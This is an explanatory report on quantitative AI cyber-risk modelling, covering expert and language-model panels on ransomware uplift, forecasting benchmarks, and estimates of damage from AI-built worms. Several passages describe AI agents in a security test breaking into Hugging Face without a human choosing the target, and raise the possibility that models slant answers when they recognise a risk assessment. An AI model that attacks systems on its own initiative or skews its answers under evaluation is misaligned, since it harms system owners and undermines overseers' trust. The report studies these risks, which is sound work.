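SaferAI had tried the procedure on a single step in a March 2025 pilot, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The step was a criminal gang creating and deploying working malware against a very large US company. Professional forecasters had put the chance of this at 25% without AI. The experts estimated how that chance would change with an AI that could solve each of five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours.

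The experts worked in two groups with the same material. Here are the published estimates for the fourth task, a puzzle that had taken the fastest team about four hours.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

The estimates within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A reasoned that many gangs have limited technical skills, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that real malware development involves many interconnected problems, which isolated puzzles don't test, and that few criminals know how to use an AI well.

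Five people are too few to prove much, the groups already differed before they talked, and they had only about five minutes to discuss each task. Even so, someone who saw only one group would have concluded that experts agree, either on nearly 60% (group A) or on 33% (group B). The ransomware study had only one workshop for its nine experts, so any agreement there could also depend on who attended.

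The discussion still helped catch mistakes. One expert lowered their estimate for the easiest task, a seven-minute puzzle, from 75% to 30% after talking to the others. According to Murray and colleagues, discussion in IDEA is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to produce a consensus. The participants asked about many ambiguities, such as how well the company defended itself, how long the gang had, and whether the AI could solve a task every time or only once.

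### Where the nine experts disagreed

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the cost of an attack, than about the probability of each step. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Even if AI made all five of the re-estimated steps certain to work, the chance of a successful attack would rise from 6.4% to about 59%, or roughly ninefold. The number of gangs has no such limit, so one expert can estimate 12 and another 200. The largest forecasts of damage therefore probably depend on how many people take up ransomware and how often they attack, and a hacking benchmark provides little evidence about either.

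Some experts thought that AI would bring in few new gangs, because getting accepted by a ransomware business is harder than the technical work. One such business, LockBit, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to skip these businesses and use old, freely available ransomware code, though victims may be less likely to believe threats from a gang with no reputation. The experts agreed that AI could speed up finding flaws and writing attack code, but questioned whether gangs would want to attack more often, since that would draw more attention.

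The chance that the victim pays was one of the most disputed probabilities. Neither benchmark includes negotiation or any other social engineering (manipulating people). The team used Cybench for this factor because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well the gang can encrypt the files. Many of the experts said it was hard to judge from those puzzles how a ransom negotiation would go. Some argued that skill at coding no longer implies skill at writing or persuasion, since developers now train models heavily on technical tasks. Murray and colleagues themselves doubt that either benchmark is a good guide to the size of the ransom.

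The team also tested whether experts were less certain when their best guesses were further from the group's average. For each expert, it calculated the rank correlation between that distance and the width of the expert's range. The correlations ran from 0.08, or almost no relationship, to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

A low score can mean that an expert is overconfident, because someone who disagrees with eight other specialists usually has reason to doubt their own answer. It can also mean that the expert knows something the others don't. The test compares each expert only with the group, so it doesn't measure calibration.

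One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline, which would mean that AI makes the attackers less effective. Murray and colleagues think this expert probably ignored the baseline. The expert may instead have thought the baseline was too high, in which case the estimate reflects a disagreement about crime without AI and gives no information about uplift. Another expert gave the same estimate for all five tasks linked to one factor. This may have been careless, but it would be a sensible answer from someone who thinks the benchmark is unrelated to the factor.

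### One expert at a time

To combine the estimates, the team turned each expert's four numbers into a probability distribution for each factor. A computer then picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplied the values to estimate yearly damage. Repeating this many times produced a spread of possible yearly damage figures in which every expert had equal weight.

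Drawing all the factors from the same expert keeps that expert's estimates together. Suppose one expert thinks that AI triples the number of gangs, the number of attempts per gang and the damage per attack, while another thinks it changes nothing. Drawing all three factors from one expert at a time would multiply total damage by either 27 or 1, for an average of 14. Drawing each factor from a randomly chosen expert would give an average of 8, and most of the results would be combinations that neither expert believes.

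The average damage in the ransomware study depends heavily on the highest answers, as the MIT panel's means do. With AI, the average was higher than three quarters of the simulated results.

The simulation still treats each expert's factors as independent of each other. If an AI is better at breaking in than the expert expected, it will probably also be better than expected at spreading through the network, and the damage could be well outside the simulated range. The factors also affect each other. Murray and colleagues note that a higher chance of success should attract more attackers, which their model leaves out. The model also assumes that companies' defences stay the same, although companies that suffer more attacks may spend more on security.

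### The case for publishing numbers

Murray and colleagues don't yet recommend using their exact figures for decisions. They argue for publishing them mainly because numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. The claim that AI "significantly" helps ransomware gangs is hard to refute, because people can agree with it while imagining very different effects. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage hardly changes, something in the model is wrong, and readers can look for the faulty factor.

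Murray and colleagues report that the team also tested whether a reviewer would notice wrong numbers. The team secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, before sending the model to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers don't simply accept what they receive, but the team tested only one reviewer, and a planted error is easier to notice than a 60% that should have been 50%.

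The ransomware study supports the argument about disagreement because it showed that the experts disagreed most about the quantities, and it recorded their reasons. To reduce the uncertainty, a researcher could start by finding out what stops people from joining ransomware gangs, instead of writing another set of hacking puzzles.

The total of $102 million is much less convincing, because its first factor could be anywhere from 1 to 40. The team publishes ranges and reasons alongside the total, but other people may quote it without them. The total would then seem more precise than it is, which would be worse than using the word "significantly".

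The published ranges also don't include the uncertainty from what the model leaves out. Splitting an attack into steps makes each question easier to answer but excludes any route that doesn't follow those steps. Risk models often include a "leak" term, a small probability that the event happens in a way nobody listed. Murray and colleagues set it to zero to keep the model simple.

In the ransomware scenario, for example, the model counts an attack as a failure if the gang steals a company's data but fails to encrypt the files. But the gang can still threaten to publish the data, and some gangs no longer encrypt files at all. If AI helps mainly with stealing data, real losses could rise while the modelled damage stayed almost the same.

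An estimate of the whole attack would include such routes if the experts thought of them, but it would not show why they disagreed. The study asked only about the steps. Asking a panel to estimate both the steps and the whole attack would be a useful test. If the steps multiply to 10% and the same experts put the whole attack at 30%, either the list of steps is missing something or their answers are inconsistent.

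### An attack without a human attacker

In July 2026, AI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though no person had chosen it as a target. An attack like that is hard to fit into a risk model whose first factor is the number of criminals.

The number of attackers is hard to define here. The operational capacity levels describe people, budgets and months of work, and an agent has none of these in the usual sense. It is also unclear whether to count each agent, the whole group of agents or the company that ran the test as the attacker, and the choice could change the number by a factor of hundreds.

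The baseline causes a worse problem for attacks by AI agents. Without AI there are none, so the numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and an expert who says that AI multiplies them by ten still gets zero. Murray and colleagues recognise this difficulty for any attack that doesn't happen yet, where experts would have to estimate an absolute number instead of a change. They also say that entirely new AI threats need a different kind of model.

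Murray and colleagues report that experts suggested scenarios in which an AI agent is the attacker, but the team chose scenarios closer to past attacks. They expected new kinds of attack to account for a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months. The break-in about seven months later shows that such an attack has now happened, but one incident doesn't refute their judgement, since ordinary crime may still have done far more damage.

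These attacks fit best in the frequency part of the formula, but with different factors. The number of criminals and their attempts could be replaced by the number of times anyone runs a capable agent with access to outside systems, multiplied by the chance that a run turns into an attack. If companies run such agents 10 million times a year and one run in 5 million turns into an attack, the estimate would be two attacks a year. Some of the later steps would still apply, because an agent also has to break in and get the access it needs. There would usually be no ransom, only the cost of recovery.

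Cybench and BountyBench measure how well a model can hack a system when asked, so they could help estimate whether such an attack would succeed. They do not measure how often a model would start one without being asked, which is what the new factor depends on. AI companies could estimate that from their own tests and from records of how their agents behave in use.

Even a good estimate of the average number of attacks a year could mislead, because agents that run on the same model and work on the same task can all go wrong together. An average of two a year might mean two separate attacks every year, or twenty at once every ten years.

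## Language models in place of expert panels

Suitable experts are scarce, and a panel takes weeks or months of their time. SaferAI's study of nine attacks needed thousands of estimates, so its human panel covered only one attack and the team had a language model play the experts for the other eight.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe a workshop at which 22 specialists discussed the shortage. Participants thought that experts on a given threat produce the most valid estimates, but only if they also understand AI, and few people know both subjects. Superforecasters might fill some of the gap, though nobody has shown that a generalist can judge how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack. Some participants distrusted simulated experts because the method is new and has little evidence behind it, but there was also strong interest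 in testing it. (Four of the report's authors work at SaferAI.)

### SaferAI's simulated panel

The simulated panel was a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering as five personas, each a written description of a cybersecurity expert with a different background. For each estimate, the model received a persona, the baseline figure and a benchmark task. It had to work out the steps needed to solve the task, judge how hard they were, make a first estimate, consider a range around it and give its final numbers. The personas didn't see each other's answers, because a second round that allowed this had made no significant difference in early trials. A human cybersecurity expert then checked all the results for implausible ones.

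Murray and colleagues had tested the approach in four ways beforehand. They checked whether the model could predict from a puzzle's description how long the fastest human team had taken to solve it, whether its estimates of uplift rose as tasks got harder, whether they moved in the right direction when the attacker got better or the target's defences changed, and how the trends in its estimates compared with those from human groups. Only the puzzle times have a known right answer. A model could pass the second and third checks even if all its estimates of uplift were double the true value.

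Both panels estimated the ransomware attack on small and medium-sized companies, so their estimates could be compared directly. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of gangs, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower.

Those gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If two of them are each 70% too low, their product is 91% too low, even when every probability is right. In some cases, the human experts expected an increase in total damage more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The close match on probabilities is less reassuring than it sounds because the quantities also account for most of the disagreement among the human experts.

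The simulated experts also differed less from each other than the human experts did, and they sometimes gave a lower uplift for a harder task. This looks like a mistake, because the instructions said that an AI able to solve the harder task could solve all the easier ones, though the model's estimates may reflect the tasks' difficulty better than the team's ranking does. The human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have led them to give steadily rising estimates.

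In two of the other eight scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the simulated panel estimated that the AI of 2025 would reduce the damage. The reason it gave was that AI tools can slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But part of the reduction came from the ranges. The team calculated each mean by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then dividing the total by six. Suppose the baseline has a most likely value of 10 gangs and a range from 1 to 40, which gives a mean of 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the 10 but narrows the range to between 8 and 12, the mean drops to 10. AI then appears to have reduced the number of gangs by about a quarter, even though only the range changed.

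### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz published a fuller version of the idea, called Scalable Delphi, in February 2026. Five personas, adapted from SaferAI's, each give an estimate with reasons. A language model moderates, summarising the anonymous estimates and reasons without recommending a number, and the personas then revise or confirm their estimates. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's ransomware study, so the two projects are not fully independent.

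Nobody can observe the true chance that a gang with a given AI would succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz tested for properties that any reliable panel should have. They mainly used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

To test accuracy, the researchers hid one AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark, showed the panel of language models how the other agents had done, and asked for the missing figure. Across three benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true results was between 0.91 and 0.98. On Cybench, the average error was 4.5 percentage points with GPT-5.1 and 4.9 with Opus 4.1. When the models saw no other results, the errors were 18.9 and 13.4 points, so the panels weren't simply remembering published scores.

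The panels' calibration was good but imperfect. On the largest benchmark, with 1,507 tasks, chance would produce a calibration error of at most about 0.6 points, but the models' errors were between 2.1 and 4.5 points. On the two benchmarks with 40 tasks, errors of that size could easily arise by chance, so passing the test there is weaker evidence of good calibration.

Lorenz and Fritz tested whether estimates depend on evidence by removing the agents' names and descriptions. One persona, given only the numbers, noticed that they rose in steps of 2.5 to 5 points and used that pattern to estimate the missing one. With the names restored, it reasoned about which agents were stronger. Accuracy improved as the panels got more information.

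Lorenz and Fritz also tried adding evidence when they repeated an expert study on how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. After the panel received a few years of newer measurements, its middle estimates fell by about 20%. For 2300 under high warming, the estimate fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. The panel clearly used the measurements, but Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that 20% was the right reduction.

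### How far the tests carry over

Predicting a benchmark score is much easier than predicting crime. The panel is given similar agents' results on the same tasks and has to predict how one more agent will score. For an attack that nobody has tried, there are no comparable results. The number of gangs that would take up ransomware also depends on policing, money and trust between criminals, and a panel could predict benchmark scores very well but have little information about any of these. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge this gap and suggest comparing estimates with controlled red-team exercises or with incidents over time.

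Comparing language models with human experts allows questions closer to the real ones, but there are no known right answers to check against. Lorenz and Fritz used language models to repeat SaferAI's small pilot on malware, in which two groups of experts had reached different conclusions from the same material. The two human groups were 16.6 points apart on average. The GPT-5.1 panel was 5.0 points from group A, which expected AI to help more, and the Opus 4.1 panel was 12.8 points from it, on the high side. Group B had argued that performance on isolated puzzles is weak evidence about real malware development. If that is correct, the GPT-5.1 panel reproduced group A's mistake.

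A later repeat of the nine-expert ransomware study gave a less reassuring result. The table below shows the panels' median estimates for an AI that can solve the hardest benchmark task, and the last row gives the product of the two medians.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
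| Attempts per year in total | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The two simulated panels had the same personas, instructions and procedure, yet one total is about 19 times the other. The Opus 4.1 panel's estimates were far above the human experts', while those from SaferAI's panel, which ran on another Claude model, had been below them. A company therefore can't correct for the bias by multiplying every simulated panel's estimates by a fixed number, such as three. Jackson and colleagues consider comparing models a more important research task than comparing prompts, and these figures support that view.

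### Five personas, one model

Agreement among five human experts is some evidence that they are right, because they have worked in different places and seen different attacks. It is weaker evidence when the five are personas running on one model, since they have all learned from the same text. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical superforecasters, the estimates in the malware pilot moved by only 3.0 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Opus 4.1. They conclude that the procedure matters more than the personas. The small change also suggests that the personas add little knowledge, which would explain why a second round had so little effect on SaferAI's panel.

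If the errors of five estimators have a correlation of 0.9, their average is about as accurate as that of 1.1 independent estimators. When errors are this correlated, a narrow spread among the personas mostly shows how consistently the model answers. Using models from different companies would help, though they are also trained on much of the same material.

Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, since the system making the estimate is the same kind of system whose risk is in question. A model that underestimates what AI can do for an attacker will do so in every persona. More capable models might also recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and slant their answers, which would be hard to detect without outside data to check against.

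### A misread question

The best argument for simulated panels is that mistakes take little effort to find and fix, and the ransomware repeat provides a good example. In its worksheet, SaferAI gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. It then asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. In each simulated panel, four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The human experts started from $550,000, as SaferAI had intended. The four personas followed the wording more literally, but their figure would count the payment rate twice, because the risk model already includes that rate as a separate factor.

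Discussion made the error worse in the Opus 4.1 panel. The one persona that had read the question as intended cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because the others' estimates were far lower. Its counterpart in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its answer and pointed out that the others were probably mixing two quantities.

Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning, clarified the wording and ran the study again. Every persona then started within 6% of $550,000. A run of the whole study with GPT-5.1 took about 11 minutes and cost $11. Going back to nine busy experts would have taken weeks. (The lower figure is exactly 70% below the higher one, which was also the largest shortfall in SaferAI's own comparison. The same misreading may have affected that panel, though the match could be a coincidence.)

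Inspecting the reasons doesn't always work well. The Opus 4.1 personas mentioned the multiplication only in their longer reasoning, not in their written explanations. On the number of gangs, both models listed the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, but one estimated 27 and the other 175. Lorenz and Fritz had a model sort 1,862 explanations from humans and simulated experts by the kinds of reasoning they contained. The kind of reasoning explained only an additional 1.8% of the variation in the estimates after accounting for the panel and the question.

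A cheap panel of language models is therefore most useful for testing a questionnaire before human experts see it, or for finding which piece of evidence an estimate depends on. Jackson and colleagues expect policymakers to trust human experts more than models, even where a model forecasts just as well, and suggest combining the two.

### How well language models forecast

In general forecasting, the best AI systems have nearly caught up with the best people. The forecasting platform Metaculus has bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every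 individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so adding more bots didn't make up for the weaker ones.

ForecastBench, another test, uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 and that the trend pointed to parity in November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, reported that parity had probably come sooner.

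The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with those of newer models. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the humans stopped competing two years ago. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus result, because people and bots competed in the same season.

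A more serious problem with using these results to support simulated panels is that some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 entrants did worse than the price they were given, and that none, including the superforecasters, clearly beat it. An entrant can therefore do well by staying close to the price, but there is usually no market price for a new kind of attack on an email assistant.

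SaferAI's questions are also conditional: how often would a gang succeed if it had an AI that could solve a particular task? In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

Few of these results bear directly on security. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes its other questions from databases such as ACLED, which records armed conflict, and from economic and stock market data. Some of the prediction market questions may concern cyberattacks, but an overall score doesn't show how well a model did on them. Jackson and colleagues note that ForecastBench has not yet targeted the technical questions most relevant to AI risk.

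*AI forecasting in 2026* warns that tests on events with known outcomes, such as past attacks, are prone to leaks, where the forecaster has access to information from after the event. Questions about future attacks avoid this and work well for common events, such as how many flaws CISA will add to its list of exploited ones next month. For an attack that has never happened, the answer will usually be "no", and the score barely separates good forecasts from bad ones. If the attack doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.1% gets a Brier score of 0.000001 and one of 2% gets 0.0004. The second forecast is 20 times the first, but their scores differ by about a fortieth of the gap that once separated superforecasters from the best models.

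## Forecasting damage from AI-built computer worms

Large computer worms have been too rare for past cases to show how likely the next one is. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each machine separately. Building a worm with AI counts as an attack with AI, even if the victims don't use AI themselves. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates how much more damage worms would do if AI helped far more people to build them. Halstead and Righetti, who work at GovAI, a non-profit that studies how to govern advanced AI, considered only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, and counted only economic losses.

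### The two worms of 2017

The reference events are WannaCry and NotPetya. North Korean hackers released WannaCry on 12 May 2017, apparently to collect ransoms, and it infected about 230,000 computers. After seven hours, a security researcher triggered a kill switch in its code, which stopped most of the damage. Russian hackers released NotPetya on 27 June. They aimed it at Ukraine, but it also hit foreign companies with Ukrainian offices, such as the shipping company Maersk, and infected roughly 670,000 computers in all.

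Halstead and Righetti put the damage at $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry and about $10 billion for NotPetya, which may make them the costliest cyberattacks ever. The figures are rough. Crosignani and colleagues (2023) estimated NotPetya's damage by adding $1.8 billion of losses at eight companies to $7.3 billion of lost revenue among firms further down their supply chains. Their total leaves out Ukrainian companies, though about three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine, and it includes sales that may have gone to rivals. Scaling up a Ukrainian minister's claim about the cost to Ukraine gives only $2.6 billion.

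WannaCry could have done much more harm without its kill switch, and NotPetya could have if it had spread between organisations instead of only within them. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have caused around $100 billion of damage in 2017. For a worm released today, they use an upper limit of $150 billion, which comes from scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's.

Older worms are a poor guide to the damage an AI-built worm could do. Tom Johansmeyer's dataset of major cyberattacks from 1998 to 2023 includes 17 worms, 15 of them from before 2009. Lone hackers probably released many of these, some to show off, and most did not damage data. Microsoft then introduced better spam filters and regular security updates, and large worms became rare. The old damage figures are also unreliable. At a US congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million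 to $30 billion.

### The exploit as the bottleneck

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit elite if it needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely, gives at least administrator privileges, and works against software on more than 10 million machines. They argue that making one is by far the hardest part of building a destructive worm.

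The events of 2017 were close to an experiment on this point. The US National Security Agency had secretly developed several such exploits, and a group called the Shadow Brokers stole them and published them on 14 April. WannaCry used one within a month, and NotPetya used two within three months. No other large data-damaging worm has appeared since 2009. Prices are further evidence. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, while the part of a worm that encrypts files sells for about $1,000. If lone hackers could make elite exploits, thousands of hackers would be selling them and the price would collapse.

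The same events also suggest that turning exploits into a destructive worm is hard. After the leak, anyone could download the exploits, but only two states used them to build major destructive worms before most users had installed the fix. Even North Korea's version was full of mistakes. So an AI that could only write exploits might not be enough for a lone hacker, although a model that good at writing exploits would probably help with the rest of the work.

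A destructive worm may not need an elite exploit either. Reviewers suggested that an attacker could combine several weaker exploits, or use a worm that spreads when people visit a popular website. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues describe a worm that uses AI agents to work out a separate attack for each target, so fixing one known flaw would not stop it. Halstead and Righetti left out all three possibilities, so their estimates cover only part of the risk from worms.

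### What one event in 26 years can support

Between 1998 and 2023, one data-damaging worm caused about $10 billion of damage, a rate of one in 26 years, or 3.8% a year. If such worms occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% a year (one every thousand years) to 21% a year (one every five years). The chance of seeing at least one in 26 years would be only 2.5% at the lower rate, and the chance of seeing at most one would be 2.5% at the higher rate.

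The count is open to dispute. If the $2.6 billion estimate for NotPetya is right, there has never been a $10 billion worm of this kind. Halstead and Righetti use a lower threshold of $1 billion for their own base rate and start in 2009, which gives two worms, a rate of about 13% a year, and expected damage on the order of $1 billion a year. None of these choices is wrong, but they move the estimated annual rate from 0% to 13% without any new evidence.

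Counting WannaCry and NotPetya as two events also overstates the evidence, because both depended on the same stolen tools. If two worms had struck at random times over 16 years, there would be less than a 2% chance that they struck within 46 days of each other. It makes more sense to count one leak that led to two worms. This widens the 95% interval, so that its top is about 220 times its bottom, compared with about 30 times for two independent events.

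A forecaster who treats the leak as the event should estimate the frequency of large worms from how often exploits of this quality reach people willing to use them and how many worms follow each time. Those people could get the exploits from a leak or from an AI model able to write them. Unlike a leak, the model could keep supplying new exploits after software companies had fixed the old flaws.

### Attacks with no record at all

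For an attack that has never happened, dividing events by years gives an annual probability of 0%, which is too low for anything possible. Two simple rules give more sensible estimates, though of different quantities.

The rule of three gives an upper bound, which is 3 divided by the number of years without an event. After 50 quiet years, the bound is 6% a year. To see where this comes from, call the yearly chance *p* and find the value that would make 50 quiet years only 5% likely:

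(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05

The solution is 5.8%. Dividing 3 by the number of years approximates it well because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Laplace's rule gives a single estimate instead:

(events + 1) ÷ (years + 2)

After 50 quiet years, the formula gives 1 ÷ 52, or 1.9%. The rule first treats every yearly chance between 0% and 100% as equally plausible, then averages them, giving more weight to those that better fit the quiet years. That starting point is high for a rare attack, since with no data the formula gives 50%. Someone who had good reason beforehand to think the attack unlikely should end up below 1.9%.

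Halstead and Righetti estimate how likely a state such as North Korea would be to release a destructive worm if it could. They note that no comparable state did so between 1998 and 2009, and infer an upper bound of 8% a year, which is 1 divided by 12 years. But if the true chance were 8% a year, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no release in 12 years, so 8% is closer to a best guess than an upper bound. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 25%. For the most capable states, they apply the same reasoning to 26 years without a worm meant to cause broad destruction and get an upper bound of 4%, where the rule of three gives about 12%. Their final ranges for these states' willingness to release a destructive worm go no higher than 5%, which looks too narrow for the evidence, though they describe their confidence as low.

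Both rules also depend on which years count. Fifty years without a certain attack may include 30 in which nobody could have carried it out, and those 30 are not evidence that attackers held back. Counting only the other 20 years raises Laplace's estimate from 1.9% to 4.5% and the rule of three's upper bound from 6% to 15%. For an attack that needs AI agents, perhaps three years are relevant. Laplace's rule then gives 20%, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 100%.

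Neither rule works if conditions change, because each treats next year as one more draw from the same process. Suppose that for 50 years only five states could carry out an attack and none did. AI then gives the same ability to 2,500 individual hackers. Those 50 years are hardly any evidence about what the hackers will do, because they reflect the choices of five governments that worry about retaliation and about harming their own allies.

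There are signs of such a change. In a preliminary count made with help from Claude, Halstead and Righetti found about four elite exploits that attackers had been caught using from 2020 to 2024, and five in 2025 alone. All were the work of states or spyware companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from early experiments with generative AI to using it on an industrial scale. Conditions can also improve, as they did after 2005, when better security ended the run of worms by amateurs. A forecaster who extrapolated from the record in 2005 would have expected far too many worms.

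### The survey

Because the record supports so few conclusions, Halstead and Righetti also ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people, some cybersecurity experts and some superforecasters, and paid participants an average of about $700 each. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 8 experts and 13 superforecasters answered. In the second, in December 2025 and January 2026, 4 experts and 13 superforecasters answered.

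Respondents considered two scenarios. In the baseline, AI stops improving. In the uplift scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. That AI has no safeguards, and anyone can download it.

The experts were people whom Halstead and Righetti could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report. Everyone received a 16-page version beforehand, without the estimates, so that respondents couldn't copy them. But respondents had presumably just read the report's argument that exploits are the hardest part, which weakens one of its main findings, that all groups held this view. They also could not discuss their answers or revise them after seeing other people's.

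### Similar totals from different attackers

Like SaferAI's ransomware model, this one breaks the risk into factors. For each of five classes of attacker, it multiplies the chance that they could build a destructive worm within a year by the chance that at least one of them would release it. If the results for the five classes are *p*₁ to *p*₅, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

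Multiplying this by the damage per attack gives the expected damage from the first large worm of the year. The model covers only the first because a large attack might make defenders more careful or inspire imitators, and either would change the odds of a second.

The table shows the median baseline answers from the second wave, with the experts' answers listed before the superforecasters'. The last column is the product of the other three.

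| Attacker | Willing | Can make the exploit | Can do the rest | Attack within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| Lone professional | 85% / 99% | 0% / 0.5% | 0% / 7% | 0% / under 0.1% |
| Team of ten, such as a criminal gang | 60% / 90% | 1% / 25% | 5% / 50% | under 0.1% / 11% |
| State such as North Korea or Iran | 57% / 18% | 27% / 70% | 55% / 95% | 8% / 12% |
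| Leading state such as the US, China or Russia | 35% / 5% | 94% / 95% | 98% / 99% | 32% / 5% |
| Any of them | | | | 38% / 26% |

The experts and superforecasters reached fairly similar totals, but they attributed most of the risk to different attackers. The experts were most concerned about leading states, and their estimate of how likely those states were to be willing to attack was seven times the superforecasters'. Most of the superforecasters' risk came from criminal teams and second-rank states, which they thought were far more capable than the experts did. These differences happen to offset each other, so the similar totals don't show that the two groups share a view of the threat.

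Withholding a powerful AI model from the public would do little to prevent an attack by a leading state, because leading states can already make the exploits. It could do much more to prevent attacks by criminal teams, especially if the superforecasters are right that in nearly every year at least one such team would be willing to attack.

Halstead and Righetti report broad agreement on the size of the risk, meaning to within roughly a factor of ten. Their own medians, multiplied in the same way, give about 4% a year, about a ninth of the experts' total, largely because they put the willingness of criminal teams and both kinds of state at 3% or 4%. Some of the agreement on capability arose because Halstead and Righetti had little evidence about mid-tier attackers and moved their estimates towards the survey's answers.

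Opinions within each group also varied widely. Some experts put the chance that a state like North Korea could make an elite exploit at 1% to 5%, while others put it above 50%. The median of four experts' answers is the average of the middle two, so the 27% in the table may not match any expert's view.

Multiplying medians is only a rough check, because there may not be any respondent who holds all the median views. Halstead and Righetti instead ran a simulation over the spread of answers, and their 90% intervals span a factor of 10 to 100. Even so, the experts' 38% is hard to reconcile with recent history. At that rate, the chance of seeing no other large worm in the eight years from 2018 to 2025 would have been about 2%.

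### How much the uplift adds

In the simulation, the uplift scenario raises expected damage from the first large worm by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. This figure is sensitive to how the model treats lone hackers. The model assumes that everyone in a class is equally capable, which is tolerable for five leading states but odd for the 10,000 to 100,000 people whom respondents counted as lone professionals. If a quarter of them had the necessary skill, there would be at least 2,500 capable attackers. But if 25% is entered in the formula as the chance that the whole class has the skill, the model gives only a one-in-four chance that anyone does. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, a separate factor for the number of attackers might have been preferable.

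The result also depends on whether AI helps with the rest of the worm. Halstead and Righetti's median estimates for lone professionals are 85% for willingness to attack and 8% for success at the other steps. With a 25% chance of making the exploit, the yearly chance of an attack is 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85, or 1.7%. If AI also made the other steps certain to work, the yearly chance would be 21%.

Besides the factors, the first wave of the survey asked about the whole risk directly, in two ways.

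| Median estimate for 2026 | Baseline | With uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, experts | about 12% | 41% |
| The same, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The groups agreed much more closely on how much the uplift scenario would multiply the risk than on the risk itself. The multiple was about three to five for every group and question. The baseline estimates of 12% and 5% both lie well within the interval from the historical record, so the record can't show which group is closer.

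Halstead and Righetti themselves find the baseline damage figures implausible, since they are about ten times the historical average. The format of the question is probably part of the reason they are so high. Respondents spread their probability over ranges of damage, and the median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance to a total between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That answer alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage, for an outcome far beyond the $150 billion that Halstead and Righetti consider the upper limit for one worm. Few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance by introspection, but which one they choose could determine most of the expected damage.

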